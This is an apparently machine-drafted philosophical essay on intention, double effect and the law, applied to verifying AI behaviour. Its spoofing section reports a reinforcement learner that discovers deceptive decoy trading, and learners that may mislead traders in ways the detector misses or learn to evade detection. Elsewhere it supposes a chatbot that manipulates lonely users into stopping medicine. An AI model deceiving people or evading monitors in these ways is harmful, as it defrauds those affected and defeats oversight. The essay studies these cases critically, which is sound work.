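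Treating an intention only as a prediction has an odd result when a harmful plan has several steps. According to Saemi, Scanlon thinks that a man who buys poison to kill his wife doesn't act impermissibly by buying it, because he can still decide not to use it. Saemi thinks the purchase is already part of killing her and therefore wrong. The disagreement would affect how a company audits an AI agent. If the agent had obtained a stolen password for a harmful plan but not yet used it, an auditor who followed Scanlon would consider the risk of what it might do next and whether getting the password was wrong on other grounds, while one who followed Saemi would conclude that the agent had already begun the forbidden act.

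Intention also affects what Scanlon calls the meaning of an act, the significance of the agent's willingness to do it for his particular reasons. In *Shoulds and Shouldn'ts*, Gibbard describes a tyrant who spares an innocent man from torture purely for good publicity. The tyrant does what morality requires, but his reason reveals his attitude to the man.

An act's meaning can make the act impermissible when people rely on that meaning. Lillehammer describes someone who pretends to care about a rich relative's health in order to benefit from the relative's will. Scanlon thinks this is wrong because it misleads the relative, so the intention matters only because of a more basic rule against misleading people. The same explanation seems to work for Kant's lying promise. A man who promises to repay a loan assures the lender that he will, and the assurance is misleading if he doesn't intend to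 repay it.

In these cases, a more basic rule explains why intention matters, but an inspector still has to consider it. If an AI system promises to delete a customer's records, she can't tell whether the promise is honest without knowing whether the system intends to delete them.

Lillehammer argues that other wrongs are partly defined by an intention. Suppose a man tells your friends, in front of you, that the judges threw you out of a talent competition in the first round. It is true and would have come out eventually, but he says it just to humiliate you. Scanlon might point out that the man is likely to bully you again, or that he took advantage of your vulnerability. Lillehammer doesn't think this fully explains the wrong. The man's intention is part of what makes it an act of humiliation, and knowing that he was humiliating you is normally enough to understand why he shouldn't have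 done it. Even if you were so used to his bullying that you no longer cared, you could still think he acted wrongly.

A defender of Scanlon could reply that a tactless friend shouldn't have told the story either. This reply doesn't apply to Lillehammer's example of someone who asks to see your papers only because he enjoys having power over you. There may be nothing wrong with asking to see papers, so the wrong seems to come at least partly from his reason for asking.

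### Whether agents can choose their reasons

Scanlon has another argument for separating an agent's reasons from permissibility. Permissibility concerns which of the available options an agent may choose. Agents can't choose what to see as a reason, so the reasons they act on aren't among their options.

McMahan describes Scanlon's example of a woman who saves a man she hates so that his heir, her political opponent, won't inherit money to campaign with. If she can't choose to save him for a better reason, either she may save him for this one or she may not save him at all. Nobody thinks she should let him die, so it must be permissible to save him for a bad reason.

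McMahan replies that her reason isn't wrongful, even if it isn't admirable. Defenders of double effect require agents to avoid wrongful reasons, but don't require them to act for the best one. McMahan also thinks Scanlon's premise would excuse too much. Suppose a man could easily save a stranger, but he is indifferent to her and has nothing to gain. The only reason to save her is that she needs help. If he can't choose to see that as a reason, he can't choose to save her, and Scanlon's premise implies that he may let her die.

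Lillehammer adds that someone might think two aims equally reasonable and freely choose between them. Markoč also rejects the argument from choice, even though it would support his conclusion.

The argument is an even weaker reason to ignore the aims of machines. A person may be unable to choose what she sees as a reason, but an engineer can choose what to reward in training. We can therefore ask whether the engineer is permitted to train a machine to pursue a certain aim, even though training may not produce exactly that aim.

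### What the victims could object to

The people beside the factory will die in the same way whichever pilot flies. Kamm argues that they can't object to the terror bomber's raid if the tactical bomber's is permissible, because they have no right that a pilot act only for the right reason.

McMahan answers that the same reasoning would undermine the distinction between killing and letting die, which Kamm and Thomson both accept in many cases. In his example, an innocent man's enemy is about to kill him. You could save the man only by shooting the enemy with a gun whose recoil would break several of your bones, so you are permitted to refuse. You then realise that the man's organs could save several other people, but that the enemy might damage them. So you shoot the man in the head yourself, and the recoil breaks your bones anyway.

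The man would have died at the same time unless you had saved him, so your shot left him no worse off than your permissible refusal to help would have. Yet shooting him still seems wrong. If so, an act can be impermissible because of a fact about the agent that makes no difference to the victim. This is a good reply to Kamm and Thomson, but not to a consequentialist, who can reject both distinctions.

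### A justification that does not run through the harm

In *Acts, intentions, and moral permissibility*, FitzPatrick (2003) defends double effect without making an act's permissibility depend on the intentions of the person who does it. On his version, as Frugé quotes it, a type of act is permissible if a good enough end justifies it and an agent could do it in pursuit of that end without intending anything illicit as a means.

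Both bombers' raids are then permissible if destroying the factory justifies the deaths, because a good pilot could fly the same mission to destroy the factory. The terror bomber's aim still reflects badly on him. But if he bombed a town with no military target, his raid would be impermissible, since the only benefit would come from killing civilians.

Frugé objects that if an act is permissible because someone could do it with a good intention, then by the same reasoning it should be impermissible if someone could do it with a bad one. The shared raid would then be both permissible and impermissible. Frugé doubts there is any reason to give possible good intentions more weight than possible bad ones.

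One adequate justification seems to be enough to make an act permissible, much as one sound proof is enough to establish a theorem, no matter how many bad proofs people could give. The terror bomber's bad reason for attacking the factory doesn't refute the tactical bomber's good one. If "permissible" means that an adequate justification exists and "impermissible" means that none does, an act can't be both. Frugé's opposite rule would also forbid removing an inflamed appendix, because a surgeon could do it to hurt the patient.

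### Calculating the verdict

FitzPatrick's version suits a machine because it depends on the situation and not on the agent's state of mind. One way to turn it into a calculation is to count only the good that would still result if the harm were prevented, subtract the harm, and permit the act if the result is positive.

Suppose the civilian deaths subtract 3 points and breaking the enemy's morale, which depends on those deaths, adds 10. Destroying a large factory also adds 10, and destroying a small workshop adds 2.

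| Target | Good without the deaths | Good that depends on the deaths | Calculation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory beside houses | 10 | 10 | 10 − 3 = 7 | Permitted |
| Workshop beside houses | 2 | 10 | 2 − 3 = −1 | Forbidden |
| Houses alone | 0 | 10 | 0 − 3 = −3 | Forbidden |

Bombing the workshop would do 12 points of good and only 3 of harm, but the calculation forbids it for both pilots because most of the good depends on killing civilians. The calculation resembles Farquhar and colleagues' method of training an agent to have no incentive to cause harm, but the calculation also subtracts the harm.

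The calculation above is less strict than Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's condition on means, which forbids an act if any bad effect is a means to any good one. If the deaths also help to break the enemy's morale, their condition would forbid both pilots from bombing the factory. The calculation would permit the bombing because destroying the factory is enough to justify the raid.

A checker could do this without any information about the pilot's mind, but it would still need an accurate causal model. The closeness problem also remains, because adding a separate variable for the enemy's belief would again excuse bombing the houses alone.

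### A loop of track

In the original trolley problem, diverting the trolley saves five people on the main track but kills one person on a side track. The five would still be safe if the trolley missed him. If each life is worth 1 point, diverting the trolley has a net value of 5 − 1 = 4, so it is permissible.

Thomson's loop case adds a stretch of track that carries the trolley back round to the five, where it will kill them from the other side unless it hits the man and stops. She thinks diverting the trolley is still permissible, because an extra bit of track can't make a major moral difference. But if we prevent the trolley from hitting the man, nobody is saved and the result is 0 − 1 = −1, so the calculation forbids an act that Thomson permits.

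McMahan doesn't share her intuition. He imagines that after diverting the trolley, the bystander finds she could free the man before it hits him. In the original case, she would clearly have to free him. In the loop case, she needs him to stay there to stop the trolley. McMahan thinks she must still free him, and that if so, it is hard to see how she could have been allowed to send the trolley towards him.

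This argument is persuasive but not decisive, because refusing to free him would be a further decision, made to keep him in the trolley's path. That decision might be wrong even if diverting the trolley is permissible when nobody can free him.

Kamm defends diverting the trolley with her doctrine of triple effect, which distinguishes doing something in order to bring about an effect from doing it because the effect will occur. Her example is a host who wants to throw a party for fun but wouldn't do so if she had to clean up alone. The host expects her guests to feel indebted and help. She throws the party partly because they will feel indebted, but not in order to make them feel that way.

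Kamm thinks the loop case is similar. The bystander diverts the trolley to remove the threat from in front of the five. This creates a second threat, from behind, which will disappear when the trolley hits the man. She wouldn't divert the trolley unless it was going to hit him, but that doesn't mean she diverts it in order to hit him.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's test of intention may or may not agree with Kamm, depending on the causal model. Applied to their own models of the loop case, the test implies that the bystander intended to hit the man.

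Suppose the model includes both threats, and the threat from behind exists only if she diverts the trolley. If the threat from in front were certain to disappear anyway, she could leave the trolley alone and all six people would survive. Removing that threat is therefore enough to explain her action, and the test implies that she didn't intend to hit the man.

The disagreement also affects FitzPatrick's version of double effect, which permits an act only if someone could do it for a good reason without intending the harm as a means. If Kamm is right, someone could divert the trolley on the loop without intending to hit the man, so FitzPatrick's version might permit it. The calculation forbids diverting the trolley because its result depends on what causes what rather than on what a good agent would intend. A checker that uses the calculation doesn't have to settle the dispute, but its programmer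 has taken a side against Kamm and Thomson. Markoč rejects both triple effect and double effect.

### What an inspector would have to establish

These positions change the specification problem in different ways.

| Position | Terror bomber on the shared raid | What an inspector has to establish | Effect on the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thomson and Scanlon | Judged like the tactical bomber | Whether the facts justify the raid | Dissolves it in most cases |
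| McMahan | Impermissible | Whether he aims at the deaths | Leaves it |
| Saemi | Impermissible | Whether he aims at something that justifies them | Leaves it |
| FitzPatrick | Judged like the tactical bomber | Whether enough good comes by a route that avoids the harm | Moves it to the causal model |

Thomson and Scanlon still need a rule that forbids killing civilians to terrify an enemy. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2019* (2019), a set of course notes, quotes Scanlon's principle for the use of force in war. It requires that the force be very likely to bring a military advantage, such as destroying enemy combatants or war materials, and that the expected harm to noncombatants be as small as possible and in proportion to that advantage. The principle doesn't mention intention, but the notes question whether it rules out terror bombing, since an enemy's surrender is also a military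 advantage. Scanlon could exclude advantages that come from killing civilians, but his principle would then need a distinction between means and side effects, much like FitzPatrick's.

Even if McMahan is right that intention matters, a person's intention may not always determine what others should do. He imagines a commander who has a good enough reason to bomb a military facility beside a children's hospital, and has to choose between two pilots. One would fly for the right reason but would probably get shot down or miss. The other would almost certainly hit the facility, but his motive would be to destroy the hospital. McMahan thinks the commander may send the second pilot, although that pilot will act impermissibly. Each of us is responsible mainly for our own intentions, and has much more reason to prevent harm than to prevent other people from acting with bad aims.

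A company that deploys a machine someone else built might claim to be in the commander's position. The developer has less of an excuse, because its training helped give the machine its aims. The commander also knows exactly what his pilot will do on this mission. Without that knowledge, he would have to ask what the pilot would do if cloud hid the facility but not the hospital.

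## Rules that do without intention

A lawmaker who doubts that anyone can find out what a machine intends can write a rule that doesn't mention intention. The rule could forbid certain effects, certain risks, or patterns of behaviour that usually go with a bad aim. Courts and regulators have used all three kinds, so we can see what these rules lose compared with rules that require intent.

### Grades of intent in criminal law

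Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, ranks the mental states that matter in criminal law, mostly in Britain and the United States. From the most serious to the least, they are:

- **Direct intent.** The result is the person's purpose or a means to it. In 1960 an English court held that a man who bribed a mayor in order to expose corruption had still intended to corrupt an official. The result doesn't have to be likely, so an assassin who takes a very long shot intends to kill.
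- **Oblique intent.** The person knows that the result is practically certain to follow if he achieves his purpose. The standard example is a man who puts a bomb on an aircraft to collect the insurance. He doesn't aim to kill the passengers, but he knows that they will die if it explodes.
- **Recklessness.** The person knowingly takes an unreasonable risk.
- **Negligence.** The person takes a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed, whether or not he noticed it himself.

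Under strict liability, the lowest level, causing the harm is enough.

Of these, only direct intent clearly separates the two bomber pilots. Both know that the civilians will almost certainly die, so both obliquely intend the deaths. English courts have accepted oblique intent as sufficient for murder in some cases. Accepting it for machines would help a court because, as Ashton points out, the court often wouldn't need to identify the machine's aim. But it would also give up the distinction that double effect depends on.

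The lower grades still depend partly on purpose. Suppose a father throws his child out of a burning house, knowing that the fall will cause serious injuries. One legal scholar whom Ashton cites would excuse him by adding a condition that nobody obliquely intends a result he is acting to prevent. The Model Penal Code, which many American states have adapted, also makes recklessness depend partly on the "nature and purpose" of what the person was doing, so a surgeon may take a risk that would be reckless in a knife-thrower.

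Recklessness is also hard to apply to machines because they can repeat the same action many times. If an action has a 1 in 1,000 chance of injuring someone, a person who does it once may be acting reasonably, but a program that does it 1,000 times has a 63 per cent chance of injuring at least one person. A court would have to decide whether to judge the single action or the whole series.

### A definition for algorithms

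According to Ashton, an algorithm must meet several conditions before we can say it intends anything. It must be able to choose between actions, predict their results with its own causal model, make plans, and prefer some states of the world to others. There must also be an accepted model of the world to compare with the algorithm's, because negligence depends on what the algorithm should have known.

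Ashton then lists twelve requirements for a definition of intent. Several of them rule out simpler definitions:

- What counts as foreseeable depends on the agent's own model, even if that model is wrong.
- An agent can intend a result that is unlikely or never happens.
- An agent that intends an end also intends the necessary means.
- We must judge the intention at the moment of acting, without hindsight.
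- An agent intends a future result only if it is committed to acting for it.

Ashton's definition of oblique intent meets these requirements well. Suppose the man's bomb on the aircraft works only one time in ten. The passengers are unlikely to die, but they almost certainly will if he succeeds in destroying the plane, so he obliquely intends their deaths. He still does if the police have secretly sold him a fake bomb, because he believes it might explode.

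The definition of direct intent is less successful. It requires that the agent could have acted differently, could observe the result, foresaw that its action might cause the result, and aimed at it. But Ashton counts an agent as aiming at a result if it had an alternative that it thought less likely to cause that result. The tactical bomber then directly intends the deaths, because he could have stayed at home. A careful driver who knows that any journey might end in a collision likewise directly intends the collision if one happens. Ashton replies that courts infer aims from actions in much this way, but concedes that a very safe self-driving car might never leave the garage. As written, direct intent covers more than recklessness does, even though it is the highest grade of intent, because the risk doesn't have to be unreasonable.

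The requirement of foresight also creates a loophole. A model-free agent doesn't predict what its actions will cause, so it may foresee nothing and intend nothing in Ashton's sense, however much harm it does. A company could benefit from building such agents.

### How a court proved an intent to cancel

In most crimes, an observer can recognise the forbidden act without knowing why somebody did it, but in some, the intention is part of what makes the act an offence. Ashton borrows the term "basis intent" for these cases. One example is spoofing. Since 2010, US law has prohibited commodity traders from "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution".

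A spoofer who wants to sell a few contracts at a high price places large orders to buy. Other traders think demand is rising and raise their prices. The spoofer then sells the contracts and cancels the large orders. A trader may legally take each of these steps for other reasons, and cancelling is very common. Michael Coscia, a commodities trader convicted of spoofing in 2015, argued on appeal that high-frequency traders cancel 98 per cent of their orders.

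The Seventh Circuit, a US federal appeals court, upheld Coscia's conviction in *USA v. Michael Coscia* (2017). He had commissioned two trading programs and used them for about ten weeks in 2011. In one series of copper trades, the software offered five contracts for slightly more than the market price, then placed large buy orders at rising prices until the five contracts sold. It then placed sell orders for 184 contracts, which pushed the price down, and bought five contracts back for slightly less. The cycle took about two-thirds of a second. The software repeated it tens of thousands of times and earned Coscia $1.4 million. He received a three-year prison sentence.

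The prosecution relied partly on statistics about his orders:

| Measure | Coscia | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Large orders filled on the Chicago exchange | 0.08% | 35.61% of his own small orders |
| Large orders open for more than a second | 0.57% | 65% for other high-frequency traders |
| Average order size relative to average trade size | 1,592% | 91% to 264% for other traders |

The programmer who wrote the software also testified that Coscia had asked him for something that would act "like a decoy". The programs cancelled the large orders after a very short time, when the small order had gone through, or when another trader accepted part of a large order. The Seventh Circuit accepted that no single piece of this evidence necessarily established spoofing, but held that the evidence as a whole allowed a jury to infer Coscia's intent when he placed the orders.

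The rule about partly filled orders seems especially revealing. The court contrasted spoofing with a legal "fill-or-kill" order, which a trader cancels unless somebody accepts all of it immediately. That trader cancels because the order is not being filled, whereas Coscia's programs cancelled when an order was starting to be filled, which is strange if the goal is to trade. Like the counterfactual tests of intention, the rule shows what the program does when it is close to achieving its supposed goal.

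The intention in this case was Coscia's, not the software's. He had chosen the cancellation rules and explained what they were for. If a program had learned those rules by itself, the statistics could have been the same, but no programmer could have testified about a decoy.

### A trading program that discovered spoofing

Byrd (2022), in *Learning Not to Spoof*, simulated such a program. The simulated market had about a thousand ordinary traders and ten high-frequency traders that predicted prices from other traders' open orders. Byrd added a reinforcement learner and rewarded it for profit, minus a small charge for each message it sent to the exchange. It could buy, sell, place a bid below the market price, refresh or cancel its bids, or do nothing.

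Byrd didn't guide the learner towards spoofing, but it learned to make money in much the same way as a spoofing program that Byrd had written by hand. A version that couldn't place the kind of bids a spoofer uses, or cancel orders, made a profit of only about $400 a day. It is unclear whether the unrestricted learner intended to cancel its bids when it placed them. It had learned which action paid best in each situation, and may not have represented the later cancellation.

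To discourage spoofing without defining it, Byrd trained a neural network to recognise it. The network received sequences of twenty actions and learned which came from the hand-written spoofer. On new examples it wrongly flagged 36 sequences and missed one. It gives each sequence a score Θ between 0 and 1. Byrd then trained another learner whose reward r for each profitable sale became

r′ = r × (1 − Θ).

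A sale worth $100 would count as only $10 if the recogniser scored the recent actions at 0.9. A second method used the recogniser to make the learner less likely to choose suspicious actions.

| Trader | Average recogniser score | Average daily profit | High-frequency traders' average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest program written by hand | 0.000 | $517 | −$1,654 |
| Learner without guidance | 0.755 | $61,764 | −$756,587 |
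| Learner with reduced rewards | 0.072 | $19,987 | −$86,130 |
| Learner with discouraged actions | 0.043 | $21,871 | −$83,964 |

Byrd concludes that the guided learners made good profits without learning to spoof. The low scores support this, but the other columns make it less certain. The guided learners earned about 40 times as much as the honest program, and the high-frequency traders lost about 50 times as much to them. Perhaps the learners found a legitimate strategy that the honest program lacked, or perhaps they misled the same traders in a way the recogniser didn't detect. Since Byrd used the recogniser both to train the learners and to judge them, its scores can't show which explanation is right. Byrd acknowledges that the method can only discourage behaviour that the recogniser detects.

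The reduced reward also discourages spoofing without forbidding it. Multiplying the unguided learner's average profit by its average score would give a reward of roughly $61,764 × 0.245, or about $15,000, still far more than honest trading earned. A learner would stop spoofing only if it found a strategy with a higher reward.

### Trades that the recogniser would misjudge

Intention was involved in training the recogniser, even though the recogniser seems to replace intention with a pattern. Byrd could label the examples because he had programmed one of the traders to spoof. With real traders, somebody would first have to establish which were spoofing, as the jury did with Coscia.

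An honest trader could easily produce the suspicious pattern. Suppose she buys some shares and places several bids for more, then sells her shares and cancels the bids when bad news arrives. Byrd gives the same sequence of actions as an example of spoofing. The recogniser has no data about the news, so it might flag her. In Byrd's simulation, a recogniser that was given only the type of each action, order or cancellation, did very well, which suggests that the honest traders there cancelled in different ways from the spoofer. In a market where honest traders cancel most of their orders, the recogniser would probably make many more mistakes.

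Some spoofers would also escape detection. Byrd's hand-written spoofer used only decoy bids, so the recogniser had no examples of decoy offers to sell, which made up half of Coscia's copper cycle. A spoofer could divide the scheme between accounts, or separate its steps with harmless orders. Byrd describes work by Wang and Wellman in which a spoofing program learned to avoid detection by making its orders resemble ordinary market-making. And a trader who places a single decoy, which someone accepts before he can cancel it, has broken the law without producing the usual pattern.

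Even a correct pattern may not separate two similar strategies that the law treats differently. Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard (2015), in *Learning Unfair Trading*, model spoofing together with "pinging", which they regard as the same basic kind of manipulation despite its different legal status. A recogniser that learned what the two have in common would flag both.

Byrd's unguided learner is the hardest case to classify. The US commodities regulator has stated that reckless trading is not spoofing, so Byrd thinks a program that spoofs inadvertently may not break the current rule. Other traders still lose money to it, so the pattern-based rule protects them better than the legal one.

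### The European ban on manipulation

The European Union changed a rule about intention while writing its AI Act. The European Commission's 2021 proposal would have banned AI systems that use subliminal techniques "in order to materially distort a person's behaviour" in a way that causes or is likely to cause physical or psychological harm. Article 5 of the final Act also covers "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", and applies when a technique has "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting behaviour. The harm must now be significant, and it can be financial, according to Recital 29 in the Act's preamble.

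Suppose a company rewards a chatbot for keeping people in conversation. The chatbot learns to tell lonely users that their doctors don't care about them, and some users stop taking their medicine. The company didn't aim to change anyone's medical decisions. The 2021 draft covered subliminal techniques but not lies. Even if it had covered lies, a regulator would have struggled to show that anyone used them "in order to" distort those decisions. The final wording can apply when a technique has that effect, even if nobody intended it.

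But the final rule is not based on effects alone. The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, give four conditions that must all hold:

1. Somebody has put the system on the market, put it into service or used it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour or have that effect, by impairing their ability to make an informed decision and leading them to decide differently.
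4. The changed behaviour causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

The word "purposefully" brings intention back into the second condition. The law firm Stevens & Bolton reads the guidelines as requiring only that somebody designed the technique to influence behaviour, not that they meant to cause harm. The guidelines list deceptive techniques separately, so "purposefully" may not apply to them. If it doesn't, an app that mistranslates the dose on a medicine bottle might count as deceptive, depending on whether deception requires an aim to mislead. Philosophers have the same disagreement about lying, and dropping "in order to" didn't resolve it.

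The fourth condition also excludes some deliberate attempts to manipulate people. A company could build a chatbot for this purpose but do it so badly that nobody is likely to suffer significant harm. This rule would not prohibit the chatbot, even though it has the forbidden objective.

The new wording makes companies look for harmful effects they didn't intend. Paul, Weiss' *European Commission publishes guidance on prohibited AI practices* advises them that some of the Act's bans can apply whatever the provider intended or knew. Under the guidelines, a chatbot's provider should build in safeguards against harmful manipulation before release, and an inspector can check those without knowing the chatbot's aims. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and the Commission gives their size as one reason to interpret the bans narrowly. The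 ban has applied since 2 February 2025, although the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in *Prohibited practices* that the guidelines are not binding.

### Risky agents without intentions

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) make a general case for rules that don't depend on intention. They argue that current AI agents don't have intentions as people do, so if liability depends on intention, a company might escape it by replacing a person with a program. For example, an American politician who sues for defamation generally has to prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. If a newspaper's software invents the story, there may be no speaker who did either.

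Ayres and Balkin would apply objective standards, such as whether someone took reasonable care, to the people and companies that design, train and use AI systems, rather than to the systems themselves. In the case of Byrd's learner, a court would ask whether a careful firm would have let it trade without testing it for spoofing, and could answer from the firm's records. Byrd suggests that regulators could require firms to use several detectors of unwanted behaviour, which fits this approach.

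This proposal deals well with compensation and prevention. But somebody has to decide what is reasonable, and the answer will change as machines improve. Ashton describes the legal scholar Ryan Abbott's worry that if one standard applied to people and self-driving cars, and the cars became much safer, even careful human drivers would eventually fail it.

Objective standards also need a defendant. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes a paper by Shruti Rajagopalan on non-human legal persons, including corporations, Hindu idols and rivers. She argues that for two thousand years these have worked through human officeholders whom the law can find, question, prosecute and replace. Some AI agents have no identifiable human in that position. She thinks that making the agents legal persons would be neither necessary nor sufficient to solve this, and that enforcement is the more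 important question.

In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) argue for keeping intention. They propose a list of factors for deciding when a court should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose, without giving the system rights or calling it a person. They rely on experiments in which AI agents kept pursuing a goal and developed new strategies for reaching it. The law firm Jones Walker summarises their view as separating an entity's legal status from how the law assigns intent and responsibility.

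Their evidence concerns features that Bratman and others use to define intention. More of it has appeared since Ayres and Balkin wrote in 2024, including the written reasoning of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. It would be odd for a court to ignore such reasoning while using a trader's cancellation rate to infer what he intended. Still, the listed factors are behavioural proxies, and each can mislead in the ways already described.

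A third proposal, made in *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025), is that developers should design AI agents to obey human laws. But an agent can't follow the US rule on spoofing without some way to tell whether it intends to cancel an order. Its designers would have to adopt a definition of intention like Ashton's or replace the rule with a stricter one, such as never cancelling a large order within a second.

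### Moral agents without minds

Philosophers have offered two opposite reasons for disregarding a machine's mental states. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Floridi and Sanders (2004) argue that a machine can be a moral agent without having mental states. They define agency at a chosen level of abstraction, which is the set of features an observer considers. At that level, something is an agent if it interacts with its surroundings, can change its state without being prompted, and can change the rules by which it acts. It is a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil.

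Byrd's learner seems to qualify, since it trades on its own, changes its policy with experience and can harm other traders. Floridi and Sanders would judge such an agent by a threshold on what an observer can see. That threshold could be set on the recogniser's score, so that an agent would be good if its score always stayed below it. They would hold a harmful agent accountable, which justifies modifying or deleting it, without concluding that it is responsible in the sense that would justify blame.

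This makes verification much easier, but only after somebody has chosen the features and the threshold. The honest dealer who reacted to bad news looks like a spoofer if the observer considers only orders and cancellations, but not if she also considers the news. The theory doesn't determine which features she should include, and someone who thinks intentions matter could ask her to include the program's internal states.

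Talbot, Jenkins and Purves (2017), in *When Robots Should Do the Wrong Thing*, start from the view that robots are not agents. Moral constraints such as "do not kill one person to save five" apply to what agents do, so a robot can't violate them any more than a landslide can. Talbot and colleagues conclude that robots should bring about the best results, as consequentialism requires, even if consequentialism is false as a theory of what people should do.

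On Talbot and colleagues' view, if bombing civilians would end a war with fewer deaths overall, it would be better for a robot to bomb them, although a human pilot might be forbidden to. They partly avoid this alarming conclusion by pointing out that the people who build the robot are agents, and that it can be wrong to build a robot that acts in the best way. The constraint then applies to the engineer. If she builds the robot to kill civilians as a means of winning, we have to judge a human's intention, which is at least a familiar task.

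This works less well when nobody intended what the machine learned to do. An engineer who trains a program to make money doesn't aim at spoofing, even if the program discovers it. A constraint on intended harm won't apply to her, so we have to ask how much of the risk she foresaw and whether she was justified in taking it. If she keeps using the program after finding out that it spoofs, she knows what it will do, and her position is closer to that of the man who bombed the plane for the insurance.

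### Accident, side effect and design

The main objection to rules based on effects is that they treat accidents, side effects and deliberate harm alike. Suppose three trading programs each cost other traders $10,000 in a day. The first has a fault that makes it place and cancel orders at random. The second cancels its bids whenever the news is bad, and the price falls as a result. The third places decoy orders. If only the loss matters, a regulator has to treat the firms running these programs the same way.

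A firm that misleads the market on purpose will do it more often, so the rule would still make it pay more over time if the regulator caught every case. But if she catches the third firm on only one day in fifty, she has to fine it more than $500,000 to make a daily gain of $10,000 unprofitable. The first firm would then pay the same fine for a fault that it reported immediately. A $10,000 fine would be fair to the first firm, but the third would pay only $200 a day on average and continue. Courts that award extra damages for intended wrongs can avoid this choice.

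A rule about risk answers part of the objection. It can excuse a firm that tested its software carefully and was unlucky, and penalise one that did no testing. It works less well for the second and third programs, because both firms may have known exactly how their software would behave and how much other traders would lose.

The difference between those two programs matters when the regulator tries to stop the harm. Even Scanlon accepts that an intention can help us predict what an agent will do next. Suppose the regulator requires every order to stay open for at least one second. The second program will probably place smaller bids, because it loses money when news arrives while its bids are open. The third was using its orders to move the price. If it can learn, it may look for another way to do that, and the regulator will then need a new rule.

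## What can be verified about an AI's moral reasoning

A regulator who stops a trading program from placing decoy orders still has to predict what the program will try next. Developers have a similar problem with language models, which now give moral advice and act as agents with access to email, money and code. A developer's claim that its model reasons well about morality could mean any of three things.

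| What the developer might mean | What would support it | Whether it is a claim about intention |
|---|---|---|
| The model acts permissibly | Records of what it did and in what circumstances | Only if permissibility depends on intention, as double effect implies |
| The reasons it gives are the ones it acted on | Evidence of what led to its decisions | Yes, whenever the reason is an aim |
| It will act well in new situations | Its behaviour in varied and unfamiliar tests | No, though knowing its aims would help to predict what it does |

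Suppose a hospital's model gives the last free bed to the sicker of two patients and explains that it did so to save her life. The act may be permissible even if the explanation is false and the model just chose the patient at the top of the list. In that case, it will choose badly whenever the sicker patient is lower down. Even if the explanation is true, the model could still choose badly next time, for instance because it can't tell which of two children is sicker.

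### The moral Turing test

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed a test of machine intelligence in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person, and the machine passes if the judge can't reliably tell them apart. In *Prolegomena to any future artificial moral agent* (2000), Allen, Varner and Zinser adapted this into a moral Turing test by restricting the conversation to morality. The test is attractive mainly because the judges don't have to agree on a moral theory first.

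This version of the test rewards talking well about morality more than acting well. Allen and colleagues therefore also considered a version in which judges read anonymous descriptions of what a person and a machine did, and say which behaved less morally. The machine passes if the judges don't pick it more often than the person.

Neither version lets the judges discover an intention. If they read only that two pilots dropped identical bombs on the same factory, they have no reason to rate one pilot below the other. If the descriptions also included the pilots' aims, someone must already have found out what those aims were.

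Arnold and Scheutz (2016), in *Against the moral Turing test*, object that imitation is the wrong thing to test. A machine could pass by giving convincing answers that have little to do with how it decides, or by matching people's mistakes when it could have done better. They propose verification instead. Designers should build a system that explicitly represents the norms behind its decisions, so that an inspector can follow its reasoning. The rescue robot that Dennis and colleagues checked works roughly this way, but a language model doesn't.

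The test still has defenders, including Bohn in *The Moral Turing Test*. Brophy (2025), in *Black Box Deployed*, also favours judging language models by what they do. Brophy considers a model fit to make moral decisions if its behaviour reliably approximates that of a good human agent, responds to correction and comes with a justification people can assess. The justification can be a "sound confabulation", Brophy's term for a good argument that the model constructs after deciding. Brophy thinks demanding full transparency is a category error, because a network with billions of parameters has no human mind to look into.

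This standard is reasonable for advice. A doctor who reads the hospital model's argument for giving the bed to one patient can judge it on its merits, wherever it came from. The standard is less reasonable for an agent that acts alone, because an argument constructed after the decision is poor evidence of how the agent will choose between the next two patients. Researchers can see more of what happens inside a model than Brophy's comparison suggests, although what they find is hard to interpret.

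### Telling competence from imitation

Haas and colleagues (2026), in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, distinguish moral performance from moral competence. A model performs well if it produces morally appropriate answers, and is competent if it produces them because of the morally relevant considerations. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the distinction follows the linguist Noam Chomsky's between knowing a language and using it.

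Haas and colleagues call the first difficulty the facsimile problem. A model trained on most of the internet has been trained on the standard moral dilemmas and what philosophers wrote about them, so it can reproduce a good answer without understanding it. UAB Reporter (2026), drawing on an interview with Joshua May, who co-wrote the roadmap, reports that the group wants testers to invent cases that no model has been trained on and design them so that the familiar answer is wrong.

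Morality also has many dimensions, so testers should vary one detail at a time and check that the AI's answer changes only when that detail is morally relevant. For example, lying to your husband is usually wrong, but it can be acceptable if you're planning a surprise party for him, and it makes no difference whether you lie on a Monday or a Tuesday. The remaining difficulty is that moral norms differ between cultures. The roadmap suggests a global effort to write local tests.

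Changing one detail at a time can show that the hospital model responds to how sick a patient is, but not what goal that response serves. A model with the goal of filling beds with the patients who bring in the most money might also favor sicker ones. The method therefore doesn't detect intention, even though it resembles the counterfactual tests of intention. May does not think that current systems have moral competence, though he expects that future ones might.

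### Scoring the reasoning

Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar argue in *Beyond Verdicts* that tests of moral competence have to assess more than whether a model reaches an acceptable verdict. The largest attempt to do this is *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 1,000 moral dilemmas, such as whether a research agent should bend its reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children. Fifty-three people with training or experience in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for good reasoning about these cases, each weighted from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important).

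A language model then checks another model's written reasoning against the criteria. The benchmark doesn't require a particular verdict. When experts wrote strong arguments for opposite conclusions about the same 30 cases, the two groups scored almost the same, 0.53 and 0.55.

Chiu and colleagues report these results for the reasoning of 14 models from 2025:

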